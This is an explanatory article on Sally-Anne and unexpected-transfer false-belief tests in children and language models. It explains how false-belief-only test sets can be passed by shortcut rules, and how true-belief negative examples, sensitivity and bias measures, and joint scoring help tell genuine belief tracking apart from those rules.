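# Sally-Anne tests of false-belief reasoning: what false-belief-only test sets miss and what negative examples add

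## What is an unexpected-transfer test?

An unexpected-transfer test is a short story in which an object moves while a character is away, followed by a question about where that character thinks the object is or will look for it. Psychologists devised it in the early 1980s to study children's theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe, know, want or intend and use that to predict their actions. More recently, researchers have given such stories to large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Whether a correct answer means the same thing from a model as from a child depends a good deal on which stories the test includes, particularly on whether the character is always mistaken.

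### The Sally-Anne story

The best-known version uses two dolls, Sally with a basket and Anne with a box. Sally hides a marble in the basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to the box. Then Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket, because Sally left the marble there and doesn't know it was moved. The child does know, so to answer correctly, the child has to name a place where they know the marble isn't.

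The experimenter also asks two control questions. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, a study of fifteen language models, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) call "Where will Sally look for her marble?" the belief question. "Where is the marble?" is the reality question, which checks that the child noticed the move. A child who missed it would say "basket" to the belief question too, and would be right by accident. "Where was the marble in the beginning?" is the memory question. It identifies a child who understands Sally's position but could still get the belief question wrong because they have forgotten about the basket.

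The control questions don't check everything a child needs to pass the test. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, point out that to answer "basket", a child must follow two characters through a narrative, realize that Sally could not have watched the switch, keep both places in mind, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look. A child who hears it as "should" will reasonably say "box".

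### From chimpanzees to Maxi

The design goes back to *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, in which Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states to others. Several commentators replied with thoughts on what would count as evidence, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) in *Beliefs about Beliefs*.

As Bloom and German reconstruct the difficulty, predicting what someone will do often takes no insight into their mind. Suppose one animal knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees another animal hunting for food. It may well expect the other to go to the basket, but it could predict this just from knowing where the chocolate is, without any notion of what the other believes. Whenever a belief is true, reasoning from the belief and reasoning from the facts lead to the same prediction, so an observer can't tell which the predictor used. The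 predictions differ only when the belief is false. If the predictor then expects the other to go to the wrong place, it can't have based that prediction on the chocolate's real location.

Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016) point out in *2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations* that Dennett wanted a natural and ideally wordless way to show that children understand false beliefs, rather than questioning them. His example was a Punch and Judy puppet show. Punch is about to punish Judy by throwing a box that he thinks she is in. The children have seen her slip out, and they "squeal in anticipatory delight". Their delight makes sense only if they know what Punch thinks and that he is wrong.

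Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, then at the University of Salzburg, turned the idea into a test in which a story is followed by a question. In PsyBlog's retelling, a boy named Maxi sees his mother bring home chocolate for a cake and put it in a blue cupboard. While he is out playing, she uses some of it and puts the rest in a different cupboard. Maxi comes back wanting chocolate, and the question is where he will look for it.

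Wimmer and Perner told two such stories to children between three and nine, and counted a child as passing only if the child pointed to the original place in both. According to their 1983 abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds passed, while 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds did. Forgetting explains only a small part of the failures, since the 4- to 6-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original location in about 20% of cases.

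A continuation of the story made the result more convincing. Maxi now wants either to tell a friend where the chocolate is or to mislead a rival. Since he still believes it is in the first cupboard, he should send the friend there and the rival to the other one, which is where the chocolate actually is. Children who had answered the first question correctly got this right 85% of the time. A child who only repeats one remembered place would struggle to do this, because the same false belief leads to different answers depending on what Maxi wants.

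The Sally-Anne version came two years later, when Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, simplified the puppet play for autistic children. They suspected that these children's social difficulties came from trouble attributing beliefs. Of the 27 children without a diagnosis, 23 answered the belief question correctly (85%), as did 12 of the 14 with Down's syndrome (86%). Only 4 of the 20 autistic children did (20%), and most of the others named Anne's box. The Down's syndrome group's high score makes a general learning difficulty a poor explanation for the autistic children's low score.

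These groups were small, but many later studies followed. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies of false-belief tasks with typically developing children. Children answered wrongly more than 80% of the time at 30 months and were right half the time at 44 months. From about four years, they did reliably better than chance. Up to about 41 months, they scored below chance because they kept naming the object's real location rather than guessing. They did understand the plot. In the main conditions, children answered 98% of the control questions correctly, although this figure overstates how well children did in the average study because Wellman and colleagues excluded conditions where many children failed those questions.

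Surface details mattered little. Children did equally well whether the character was a doll, a picture or a living person, and whether the question was where Maxi will *look* or where he *thinks* the chocolate is. Presenting the move as a deliberate trick on Maxi raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.9, but it helped at every age and did not change the overall trend.

At least in children, a failure is harder to interpret than a success. Bloom and German describe a "false photograph" task, in which the experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds fail this task too, although it doesn't involve beliefs, so their failure on the Sally-Anne test may come from a general difficulty in setting aside what they can see to be true. Older autistic children pass the photograph task but still fail the Sally-Anne test, which does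 point to a difficulty with beliefs. Bloom and German conclude that failing a false-belief test need not reveal much about a child's concepts, but passing does. A pass by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee, for example, would be a major finding. This conclusion assumes that the test can't be passed without reasoning about beliefs, which is disputed for language models.

### The same story with a true belief

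Every false-belief story has a close relative in which the character knows the truth. Shapira and colleagues print such a pair in an appendix. Natalie and Michal are in a room, and Natalie puts a ring in box A. She leaves. Michal moves the ring to box B, and Natalie comes back. Where will she look for the ring? In box A, as with Sally. In the other version Natalie never leaves. She puts the ring in box A, Michal moves it to box B, and the question is the same, but now the answer is box B. (ChatGPT answered box A both times.)

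With the two control questions added, the answers are these:

| Question | Natalie was out during the move | Natalie was in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: where will Natalie look? | Box A | Box B |
| Reality: where is the ring? | Box B | Box B |
| Memory: where was it at the start? | Box A | Box A |

Only the top row changes. The belief answer matches the memory answer when Natalie was out of the room and the reality answer when she was in it. The false-belief story therefore exposes anyone who answers from reality, which was Dennett's worry and is the mistake three-year-olds make, but not someone who always names the place where the object started.

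Shapira and colleagues call the first story a positive example and the second a negative example. The terms come from classification, where a positive case has the feature of interest, here a false belief, and a negative case lacks it. "Negative" doesn't refer to the word "not", which appears in neither of Natalie's stories, and a positive example can contain many negations. In one false-belief story from the same study, a bottle has beer in it and no wine, but is labeled "wine" and not "beer". The story is a positive example because Mark reads the label and forms a false belief.

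A positive-only set contains false-belief stories but no true-belief stories. One example is ToM-k, the set of stories written for Michal Kosinski's 2023 study of language models. A mixed set, such as the computer-generated ToMi from 2019, contains both kinds of story.

Long before anyone tested a language model, psychologists used true-belief versions to check that three-year-olds who failed the Sally story could follow it. Three-year-olds typically pass the true-belief version, so they evidently can, though some older children surprisingly get it wrong. When a language model already passes the false-belief story, the true-belief version helps to interpret that success instead of a failure.

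An experiment by Moll and colleagues, based on Dennett's puppet-show idea, shows how much difference the comparison can make. The children were two and a half years old, too young for the usual questions, so the researchers filmed their faces for signs of tension such as lip-biting or a furrowed brow. In each show, a puppet left a treasured object in a box, a second puppet maliciously spoiled it, and the first came back to fetch it. One group of 16 children saw some shows in which the owner had been away and others in which the owner had watched. They looked tense in 31% of the false-belief shows, which by itself might suggest that they understood the owner's mistake. But they also looked tense in 28% of the true-belief shows, so they may simply have felt sympathy for a victim. Moll and colleagues then repeated the experiment with new children and made the damage an accident. These children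 looked tense in 44% of the false-belief shows and 6% of the true-belief shows, a difference that the owner's false belief could explain.

Natalie's true-belief story is shorter than its false-belief partner, has no exit, and leaves the reader to assume that she watched Michal move the ring. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses more closely matched pairs. In one, Sean puts his book in a box, and Anna later moves it to a basket. Sean goes to the kitchen and comes back in both versions, but he leaves after watching Anna move the book in the true-belief version and before she moves it in the false-belief version. Each passage mentions each of the object's two locations exactly twice, and the researchers varied which location comes first and which comes last across the set. They wrote twelve basic stories in sixteen versions each, making 192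 passages, half with a true belief and half with a false one.

### Beliefs about beliefs, and boxes with the wrong contents

All the belief questions so far concern a first-order belief, which is a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief, and it is tested by a question such as "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" In the standard story, the first-order and second-order questions have the same answer, the basket. If Sally had secretly watched through the keyhole, she would look in the box, but Anne, who doesn't know that Sally watched, would still expect her to look in the basket.

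Children are given questions about second-order beliefs at a somewhat later age. *John thinks that Mary thinks that…*, a study of these beliefs, tested children between five and ten. The nesting could in principle continue indefinitely, but Premack and Woodruff remark that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

Several studies pair the transfer test with an unexpected-contents test. A child opens a familiar package, such as a Smarties box, finds pencils inside, and then says what another person will think is in it. Four- and five-year-olds usually answer "sweets" and three-year-olds answer "pencils", according to *Preschoolers represent others' false beliefs about emotions* (2021).

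### Giving the test to a language model

A language model gets the story as text, and there are several ways to take its answer. The one closest to how such a program works is sentence completion. The researcher ends the story with an unfinished sentence, such as "Sean thinks the book is in the", and reads off the probability that the model gives to each place as the next word. Trott and colleagues did this with GPT-3, a model made by OpenAI, and reduced the two probabilities to one number:

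log p(original place) − log p(new place)

If the model gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, the result is log 3, or about 1.1 in natural logarithms. A positive result means the model favours the original place, which is correct when Sean was away and wrong when he was watching. The remaining 0.2, spread over all other words, does not affect the result. This keeps the scoring simple, but a model can count as right even when its most likely next word was neither place.

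GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 don't provide their probabilities, so Shapira and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions, with the possible answers listed under the story and an instruction to pick one. Some tests also began with a solved example to show the expected format, but the more conversational models still sometimes replied "both" or "none of the above". Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer raised GPT-4's score from 70% to 73% on a sample of ToMi questions. Shapira and colleagues think a model that reliably understands beliefs should do well however the question is asked.

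In the free-answer format, the model can write any answer, and the researcher judges whether the answer fits. The people in Trott and colleagues' study answered in roughly this way, each reading one passage and typing a single word to finish the last sentence. As a check, the researchers also scored GPT-3's most probable next word, whatever it was.

Wording needs more care with a model than it seems to need with children. Wellman and colleagues found no difference between asking children where Maxi will look and asking where he thinks the chocolate is. But with GPT-3, "Sean thinks the book is in the" made the original location a more likely answer, and "Sean goes to get the book from the" made the new location more likely, regardless of what Sean had seen. Trott and colleagues interpret this as GPT-3 treating an explicit "thinks" as a hint that the belief is false, and they suggest that a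 program could learn this association from the statistics of ordinary text.

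## Why can a set of false-belief stories be passed without tracking beliefs?

Tracking beliefs means keeping a record of what each character has seen or been told, updating it as the story goes on, and answering from it. Sally's record has one entry, "marble in the basket", which doesn't change when Anne moves the marble. But the basket is also where the marble started, so a much simpler method, naming the marble's first location, gives the right answer too.

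### Rules that ignore what the character knows

A response rule is a fixed way of answering that ignores what the character knows. The simplest one that works for Sally is "name the original place", which also works for every other transfer story in which the character misses the move. If the story has only two places, "name the place where the object is not" works too. So does "assume the character is wrong", which sounds more like thinking about minds but gives the same answer. The marble is in the box, so if Sally is wrong, she must look in the basket, the only other place.

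Natalie's two stories, in which a ring moves from box A to box B, show where these rules break down.

| Way of answering | Natalie was out (correct: A) | Natalie was in the room (correct: B) |
|---|---|---|
| Track Natalie's belief | A, right | B, right |
| Name the original place | A, right | A, wrong |
| Name the place where the object is not | A, right | A, wrong |
| Assume the character is wrong | A, right | A, wrong |
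| Name the place where the object is | B, wrong | B, right |

The bottom row is the typical answer of a three-year-old. It fails every false-belief story and passes every true-belief one, so a set needs both kinds. A test made only of true-belief stories would be no improvement on a false-belief-only set, because a different rule would pass it without tracking beliefs.

The usual control questions don't help much here. A respondent can name the first place when asked where the marble was at first, what Sally thinks or where she will look, and name the current place when asked where the marble is. This answers the memory, belief and reality questions correctly without tracking what Sally saw. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) repeats every story with the two places swapped, which catches a model that tends to put cats in boxes whatever the story says.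 A respondent that follows the first-place rule still passes, because the correct answer to the belief question is still the first place.

Psychologists trusted false-belief stories partly because Dennett's argument seemed to rule out other ways of passing them. Hedger and Fabricius (2011) point out in *True Belief Belies False Belief* that his argument holds if children can answer only from reality or from an understanding of beliefs. In 2000 Fabricius and a colleague proposed a third way, perceptual access reasoning. A child using it thinks that Maxi can't see the chocolate, so he doesn't know where it is, so he will get it wrong. Because the story has only one wrong cupboard, the child picks the correct answer without crediting Maxi with a false belief.

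This is a more careful version of "assume the character is wrong". Suppose Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, then goes out and comes back. He knows where it is but can't see it through the cupboard door, so a child reasoning this way should again expect him to go to the empty cupboard. The account therefore predicts that three-year-olds, who answer from reality, will pass this true-belief story, four- and five-year-olds will fail it, and older children will pass again. Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues, in *True or False*, tested for this odd pattern and found it. On this account, children only apply the reasoning when the character comes back to a new situation. A child reasoning this way would probably get Natalie's true-belief story right, because she never leaves, but would get Sean's wrong, because he leaves in both versions of his.

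Adding an irrelevant third cupboard to the story also helps to tell the rules apart. A child who merely expects Maxi to be wrong then has no reason to choose the original cupboard over the third, while a child tracking his belief does. Hedger and Fabricius report that many five- and six-year-olds who passed the standard tasks chose the irrelevant option when it was available, but a separate team used a simpler version and rejected the hypothesis that children pass by merely expecting Maxi to be wrong. For a language model the extra cupboard is only a partial fix, because the rule "name the original place" gives the right answer however many cupboards there are.

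Test writers can look for such rules by turning each one into a tiny program and scoring it. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, asked a language model to suggest shortcuts from a sample of each test, then tested each one on questions they had held back. They flagged a rule if it beat the baseline (guessing or always giving the most common answer, whichever scored higher) by at least 20 percentage points. With this check and another for telltale wording, they found shortcuts in four of eight theory-of-mind sets. The worst was Hi-ToM, whose questions go up to the fourth order, as in "Where does Nathan think that Emma thinks that Jack thinks…". A rule that always answers with the place where the object was when the outermost character left the scene scored 95% overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions. For a first-order question that rule is quite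 close to belief tracking, but for a fourth-order one it ignores every character except Nathan. The same audit of a positive-only set of transfer stories would take one line of code, and the original-place rule would score 100%.

Cruder rules can also work if the stories allow them. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave a small model short texts in which Ben thinks a cup is blue and Anna knows it is really red, and asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The model was right 28% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two colours. It scored 94% on a variant that mentioned only one colour, because it only had to repeat that colour.

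### The horse that could add

This problem is usually named after Clever Hans, a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When Hans had to tap a number shown on a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8% if not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when they repeated the sums with the answers known.

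In tests with large blinders, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that the failures couldn't be blamed on the horse being tired. Hans was watching for a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when he reached the right number of taps.

Thousands more sums in front of a questioner who knew the answers would not have settled whether Hans could add, because a horse that watches heads gets them right just as a horse that adds does. False-belief stories have the same weakness, because a model that follows the original-place rule and always names the place where the object started gives the same answers as one that tracks beliefs. Shapira and colleagues named their study after the horse and ask whether models have a general ability or rely on memorization and shallow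 rules of thumb. Hans got his cue from people in the yard, while a language model can get one from the text of the story.

### How much is a passed story worth?

It's possible to put numbers on this. Suppose that belief tracking and the original-place rule are the only two candidates, and that a model using either one slips 5% of the time and names the other place. Each passed story then changes the odds between them as follows:

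odds after = odds before × (chance of a pass if tracking) / (chance of a pass if using the rule)

Belief tracking and the rule each give a 0.95 chance of passing a false-belief story, so a pass doesn't change the odds between them. Twenty passes in a row have a 36% chance under either explanation, so someone who thought the rule ten times likelier beforehand should still think so afterwards.

In a true-belief story, where the character saw the move, a model that tracks beliefs still passes with probability 0.95. A model using the original-place rule passes only when it makes an error, with probability 0.05. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds in favour of tracking by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and two passes multiply them by 361. Odds of 100 to 1 against tracking would become about 3.6 to 1 in favour after two passes. Each failure divides the odds in favour by 19.

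The value of a pass depends on the rival:

| Rival to belief tracking | Each false-belief story passed | Each true-belief story passed (character saw the move) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the original place | × 1 | × 19 |
| Name where the object is | × 19 | × 1 |
| Guess between the two places | × 1.9 | × 1.9 |

Twenty passes on false-belief stories multiply the odds of belief tracking over guessing by 1.9 to the power 20, or about 376,000, and the odds over the reality rule by far more, but they don't help rule out the original-place rule. This is also why Hedger and Fabricius think that one true-belief task and one false-belief task are enough to sort children. Passing both indicates an understanding of belief, passing only the true-belief task indicates answering from reality, and passing only the false-belief task indicates perceptual access reasoning. That seems a bit optimistic for a single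 child, since a guesser passes both a quarter of the time.

The factor of 19 also assumes that slips happen 5% of the time. If they happen 20% of the time, it falls to 0.8/0.2 = 4. The factor applies only when the rule gives the wrong answer. In a true-belief story where nobody moved the object, the original place is correct, so a pass again gives a factor of 1. Multiplying the factors also treats the stories as independent. Twenty stories from one template, with only the names and furniture changed, probably share any quirk that helps or hurts the model, and together could provide little more evidence than one story. The calculation also compares tracking only with the rule that went into it. A more sophisticated rule that fits both kinds of story would predict the passes as well as tracking does.

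### A model that tracks beliefs some of the time

A model may use different methods on different stories. Suppose it tracks the character's belief on a share t of the stories, names the object's original location on the rest, and applies both methods without error. Both methods give the right answer on false-belief stories, so the model scores 100% whatever t is. On true-belief stories in which the character saw the move, only tracking the belief gives the right answer, so the model scores t.

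With t = 0.3, the model tracks beliefs 30% of the time and scores 100% on false-belief stories and 30% on the others. On a set with only false-belief stories, it would score 100% even at t = 0. An equal mix of the two kinds gives an average of (1 + t)/2, or 65% here. If the model also slips 5% of the time, it scores 95% on false-belief stories and 0.05 + 0.9t, or 32%, on the others.

A model's scores depend on what it does when it isn't tracking beliefs. If it falls back on naming the object's real location, the scores are reversed: t on false-belief stories and 100% on true-belief ones. If it guesses between the two locations, it scores (1 + t)/2 on both. Three models could therefore track beliefs equally often and score very differently on a set with only false-belief stories.

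### Sensitivity and bias

Let F be the share of false-belief stories in which the model names the original place, and let T be the share of true-belief stories in which it does so, again using stories where the character saw the move. Naming the original place is right in the false-belief stories and wrong in the true-belief stories.

sensitivity = F − T

bias = (F + T)/2

Sensitivity is how much more often the model names the original place when the belief is false than when it is true. Bias is how often it names the original place overall, on an equal mix, with 0.5 as the neutral value. Here are the three models with t = 0.3:

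| When not tracking, the model… | False-belief score | True-belief score | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| names the original place | 100% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| guesses | 65% | 65% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| names the real location | 30% | 100% | 0.3 | 0.15 |

In this simple setup, sensitivity always equals t. A positive-only set measures only F, which can rise because the model has become better at telling the two situations apart or because it names the original place more often in general. We can't tell which without T. Average accuracy on an equal mix avoids this ambiguity because it equals (1 + F − T)/2, which depends only on sensitivity. But it hides the bias, so it's worth reporting the two scores separately.

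This kind of bias shows up in practice. GPT-3 leaned towards the original place when the last sentence used the word "thinks". In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the same 192 passages. People were well ahead on sensitivity, with a larger difference between F and T than any of the models. But "thinks" also made people name the original place more often, and the effect was no different from that in a mid-ranked model. The suggested reason is that "John thinks A" weakly implies that A is false, since a speaker who was sure of A would more naturally say "knows".

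Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave those passages to 17 models and found the pattern expected from a shift in bias. Using "thinks" raised accuracy on false-belief stories and lowered it on true-belief stories. Larger models also did better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief stories. On a set with only false-belief stories, this would have looked like straightforward progress. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue for judging the two scores together, but they don't conclude that the models lack theory of mind. The arithmetic supports that caution, because a model can have a strong bias and some real sensitivity at the same time.

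High sensitivity doesn't prove belief tracking either, because the model's answers could depend on any difference between the two kinds of story. If every false-belief story contains "while she was away" and no true-belief story does, a model could have a sensitivity of 1 by responding to that phrase alone.

### Scoring stories together

A joint score counts a story, or a group of related stories, as passed only if the respondent answers every question in it correctly. For example, a pair might contain one false-belief story and one true-belief story in which the character saw the move, each with one belief question that has two possible answers. The original-place rule and the reality rule each get exactly one of the two questions right, so both average 50% but have a joint score of zero. A guesser passes the pair with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

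Requiring more correct answers per task makes it harder to pass by guessing. A guesser has a 1/256 chance of getting eight two-way questions all right. In Kosinski's test, each task consists of eight stories: a false-belief story, three true-belief variants and the reversed version of each. Every story comes with one question about the character's belief and one about reality, so a model has to get sixteen answers right to solve the task. Guessing between two answers each time would succeed once in 65,536 attempts on average.

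The drawback is that a joint score falls as more questions are grouped together, even when the model is equally accurate on every question. If it is right 95% of the time and its errors fall at random, it passes a pair with probability 0.95² = 0.90 and a sixteen-question task with probability 0.95¹⁶ = 0.44. At 99% accuracy, it would still fail about one sixteen-question task in seven.

This makes it risky to compare joint scores over groups of different sizes. A model that passes 60% of four-question tasks would, at the same accuracy per question, pass only 0.6⁴ = 13% of sixteen-question ones. If the twelve extra questions come mostly from true-belief stories, the drop could be mistaken for a weakness on true beliefs, even if the model answers those questions as accurately as the rest. Comparisons with children need the same caution. Kosinski compares the models' joint scores with children's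 averages on ordinary false-belief tasks and notes that the scoring is stricter than is usual in human studies. A six-year-old who had to answer all sixteen questions correctly would presumably also do worse than those averages.

Errors don't always fall at random. A model that gets every question wrong in one task out of twenty and every question right in the others has 95% accuracy per question and a joint score of 95%. If it makes the same number of errors but each falls in a different task, the joint score drops to 20%. So reports should give the accuracy for each kind of question next to the joint score.

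Shapira and colleagues recommend pairing a difficult question with an easy one and requiring correct answers to both. Where pairing is awkward, they suggest splitting the test by type of question and using the lowest score. If the test is split into false-belief stories and true-belief stories in which the character saw the move, the original-place rule again scores zero.

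## Which kinds of negative example are there, and what does each rule out?

A false-belief story becomes a negative example when a change to it leaves the character with a true belief. Test writers have made that change in at least six ways, and each detects some response rules but not others. The ways are easiest to compare on a single story, such as one about a cat.

John and Mark are in a room with a cat, a box and a basket. John puts the cat in the basket, closes the basket and goes to school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to the box, closes the box and goes to work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. In the final wording of Kosinski's test, the model completes one sentence about the cat ("The cat jumps out of the…") and one about John ("John will look for the cat in the…"). The correct completions are "box" and "basket". The lids have to be closed because otherwise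 John might see the cat from the door.

### Giving John a true belief

Kosinski wrote three true-belief versions, each of which removes something that the false belief depends on and changes little else.

In the first example, John is still in the room when Mark moves the cat into the box. Both then leave for work, and John comes home later that day. He should look for the cat in the box, because he was there when Mark put it in.

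In the second, John misses the move as before, but Mark phones him at the end of the story and says the cat is now in the box. The story includes the line "John believes Mark", so he should again look in the box. John knows about a move he never saw, so a model can't get the answer just by checking whether he was in the room.

In the third version, the cat ends up where it started. While John is at school, Mark takes the cat out of the basket, plays with it for a while and puts it back. John should look in the basket, and he will find the cat there. His belief is still true even though he missed what Mark did.

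*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) alters an earlier wording of the same story in four ways. In the earlier wording, nobody closes the containers, and the story ends after John's return with the sentence "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away."

Two of the alterations let John see the cat when he walks in, so he should go to the box. One replaces the basket with a glass chest and the box with a transparent plastic one. The other changes "in" to "on", so that John leaves the cat on the basket and Mark moves it onto the box, and adds that John looks around the room. Ullman also tried a version with ordinary containers where the cat's tail sticks out of the box.

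In a third alteration, Mark calls John before the move to say that he is *going to* move the cat to the box, and John believes him. John should therefore look in the box, provided he assumes that Mark went ahead. Kosinski's call avoids this assumption because Mark reports a move that has already happened. In another of Ullman's variants, John asks Mark to move the cat.

The last alteration leaves the story almost unchanged. John and Mark both come back, and the question is where *Mark* will look. Mark put the cat in the box, so he should look there. Ullman argues that Mark's mind is no harder to reason about than John's, but that a model that has learned to answer with the empty container, perhaps from many Sally-Anne stories in its training text, will answer that Mark looks in the basket too.

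### Swapping the two places

The reversed story is another false-belief example, not a negative one. John puts the cat in the box, Mark moves it to the basket, and John still believes it is in the box. Only the correct word has changed, from "basket" to "box".

Swapping the box and the basket guards against a preference for one of the words. With no information about where the cat was, ChatGPT-4 predicted that John would look in the box 61% of the time and in the basket 31% of the time. A strong enough preference could lead a model to the right answer in one version, but it would then get the other wrong. A model that follows the original-place rule would still pass both, because its answer swaps along with the correct one.

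### Which rules each story catches

The table below shows the results of eight response rules on the stories. The first four rules are simple, the next three depend on a detail of the plot or wording, and the last connects each person with the container they used. The two phone calls give the same results, so they share a column. The two stories in which John can see the cat share one for the same reason. For the rule "always answer 'basket'", the glass chest counts as the basket.

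| Response rule | False belief | Reversed | John is present | Mark phones John | Mark puts the cat back | Transparent, or "on" | Question about Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct answer* | *basket* | *box* | *box* | *box* | *basket* | *box* | *box* |
| Name the original place | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Name the place where the cat is not | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
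| Name the place where the cat is | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Always answer "basket" | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Name the original place if the text has "while John is away", otherwise the real one | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Name the original place unless someone phones John, then the real one | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail |
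| Name the empty place if Mark handled the cat in John's absence and nobody phoned, otherwise the real one | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Name the place where the person in the question put the cat | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass |

Every column has at least one pass, so no single story excludes every rule. A negative example can never exclude the rule of naming the cat's real location, because that answer is right whenever John's belief is true.

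The story in which Mark puts the cat back does not rule out the original-place rule, because the cat ends up where it started. If a test used only this kind of negative example, a model could still score 100% by naming the original place every time. The story does rule out "name the place where the cat is not", which gives the box as the answer when John will look in the original place. The story in which John is present rules out both rules.

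The three plot-based rules show why each of Kosinski's versions is useful, including the other two controls. A model that reacts to the phrase "while John is away" passes the story in which John is present, since the phrase is missing there, and fails only when Mark phones John. A model that reacts to phone calls passes the phone-call story but fails when John is present. The third rule assumes John is mistaken whenever someone handles the cat without his knowledge, which is an understandable way to read a story. It gives the right answer when John is present and when Mark phones him, and fails only when Mark puts the cat back. Together with the false-belief story, the three controls catch all eight rules.

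A model could still pass both the question about Mark and the ordinary question about John by connecting each name with the container that person used, John with the basket and Mark with the box, regardless of what either of them saw.

The story in which John can see the cat is the best negative example by the table alone, because it catches every rule except the one no true-belief story can catch. But a model can also fail this story for reasons that have little to do with beliefs.

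### What makes a good negative example

A good negative example changes few words, because the more a variant differs from the original, the harder it is to tell which difference a model responded to. Kosinski's versions mostly change little, though the one where John is present also changes his destination from school to work, for no obvious reason.

Even a few changed words can alter how often a story mentions each container. In the original cat story, the basket comes up four times and the box three times. In the version where Mark puts the cat back, the basket comes up six times and the box only once, in the opening list. A model that picks the container mentioned most often will get both questions right. Kosinski controlled for this in his unexpected-contents stories, which mention the label's word and the contents' word equally often.

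Trott and colleagues solve the problem by adding a second mention of the basket. When Sean puts his book in the box, he also picks up a sweater from the basket, which doesn't affect the plot. The same approach would work in the story about the cat. While Mark is playing with the cat, he could fetch a toy from the box and put the toy back there afterwards.

The order of mention also matters. In Trott and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3 was more likely to name the original place when the passage mentioned it first. This raised the log-odds by 1.32, multiplying the odds by about 3.7. Which place was mentioned last made no significant difference. They could measure these effects because they varied the order independently of what Sean knew. In the cat story, the cat's destination, the box, is both the first and the last container mentioned. Reversing the story doesn't change the destination's position,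 because Kosinski also swaps the names in the opening list. A model that favors the first container mentioned would therefore do worse on the false-belief story and better on the one in which John is present, for reasons unrelated to John.

A test set with balanced wording can still have too little variety. Trott and colleagues use only one kind of true-belief story, in which the character is present for the move. In the pair about Sean, only the false-belief passage contains "While he is away", so a model could tell the two apart by that phrase. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which uses only passages from this set, lists that narrow choice among its main limitations.

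Light editing can also leave in a sentence from the original that no longer fits. Ullman keeps "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away" in both versions where John can see the cat, and in the one with the phone call. When the containers are transparent, the sentence is still technically true, because John doesn't know how the cat got into the box. But it strongly suggests, right before the question, that he is mistaken. After the phone call it is close to a contradiction, since Mark has told John what was going to happen and John believed him. In the question about Mark it becomes "They don't know what happened", which a reader could take to mean that something else happened after Mark left.

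There is some sign that the sentence about not knowing affects models' answers. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) rewrote Ullman's stories in case the originals were in newer models' training data. They changed the cat to a flower and John to Adu, but kept the sentence. On the "on" version, the reasoning from Anthropic's model Claude treated Adu's not knowing what had happened while he was away as the key point, and Claude answered that he would look in the wrong place. De Haan and colleagues think the model failed because the solution requires picturing the scene. That could be right, but their version also leaves out Ullman's statement that the character looks around the room. It would be easy to test the two explanations by deleting the sentence about not knowing and restoring the one about looking around. Kosinski's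 final wording no longer includes the sentence about not knowing.

### Skills other than belief tracking

To see why John's belief is true in the transparent version, a reader has to know that people can see through clear plastic, and assume that John looks towards the box and recognizes the cat. None of this is in the text. Kosinski makes this objection himself. He suggests that a model may fail the transparent stories because it doesn't understand transparency, and compares this to underprivileged children failing an intelligence test item because they didn't know what a regatta was.

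In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) separated these steps by adding them to the text one at a time. They used the unexpected-contents version, in which Anna reads a misleading label on a transparent container. GPT-4 answered correctly about 20% of the time on the plain version and about 90% of the time when the text said that Anna looks at the container and recognizes what is inside. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in inferring what Anna knows from the fact that the container is transparent, although "recognizes what is inside" comes close to stating her belief.

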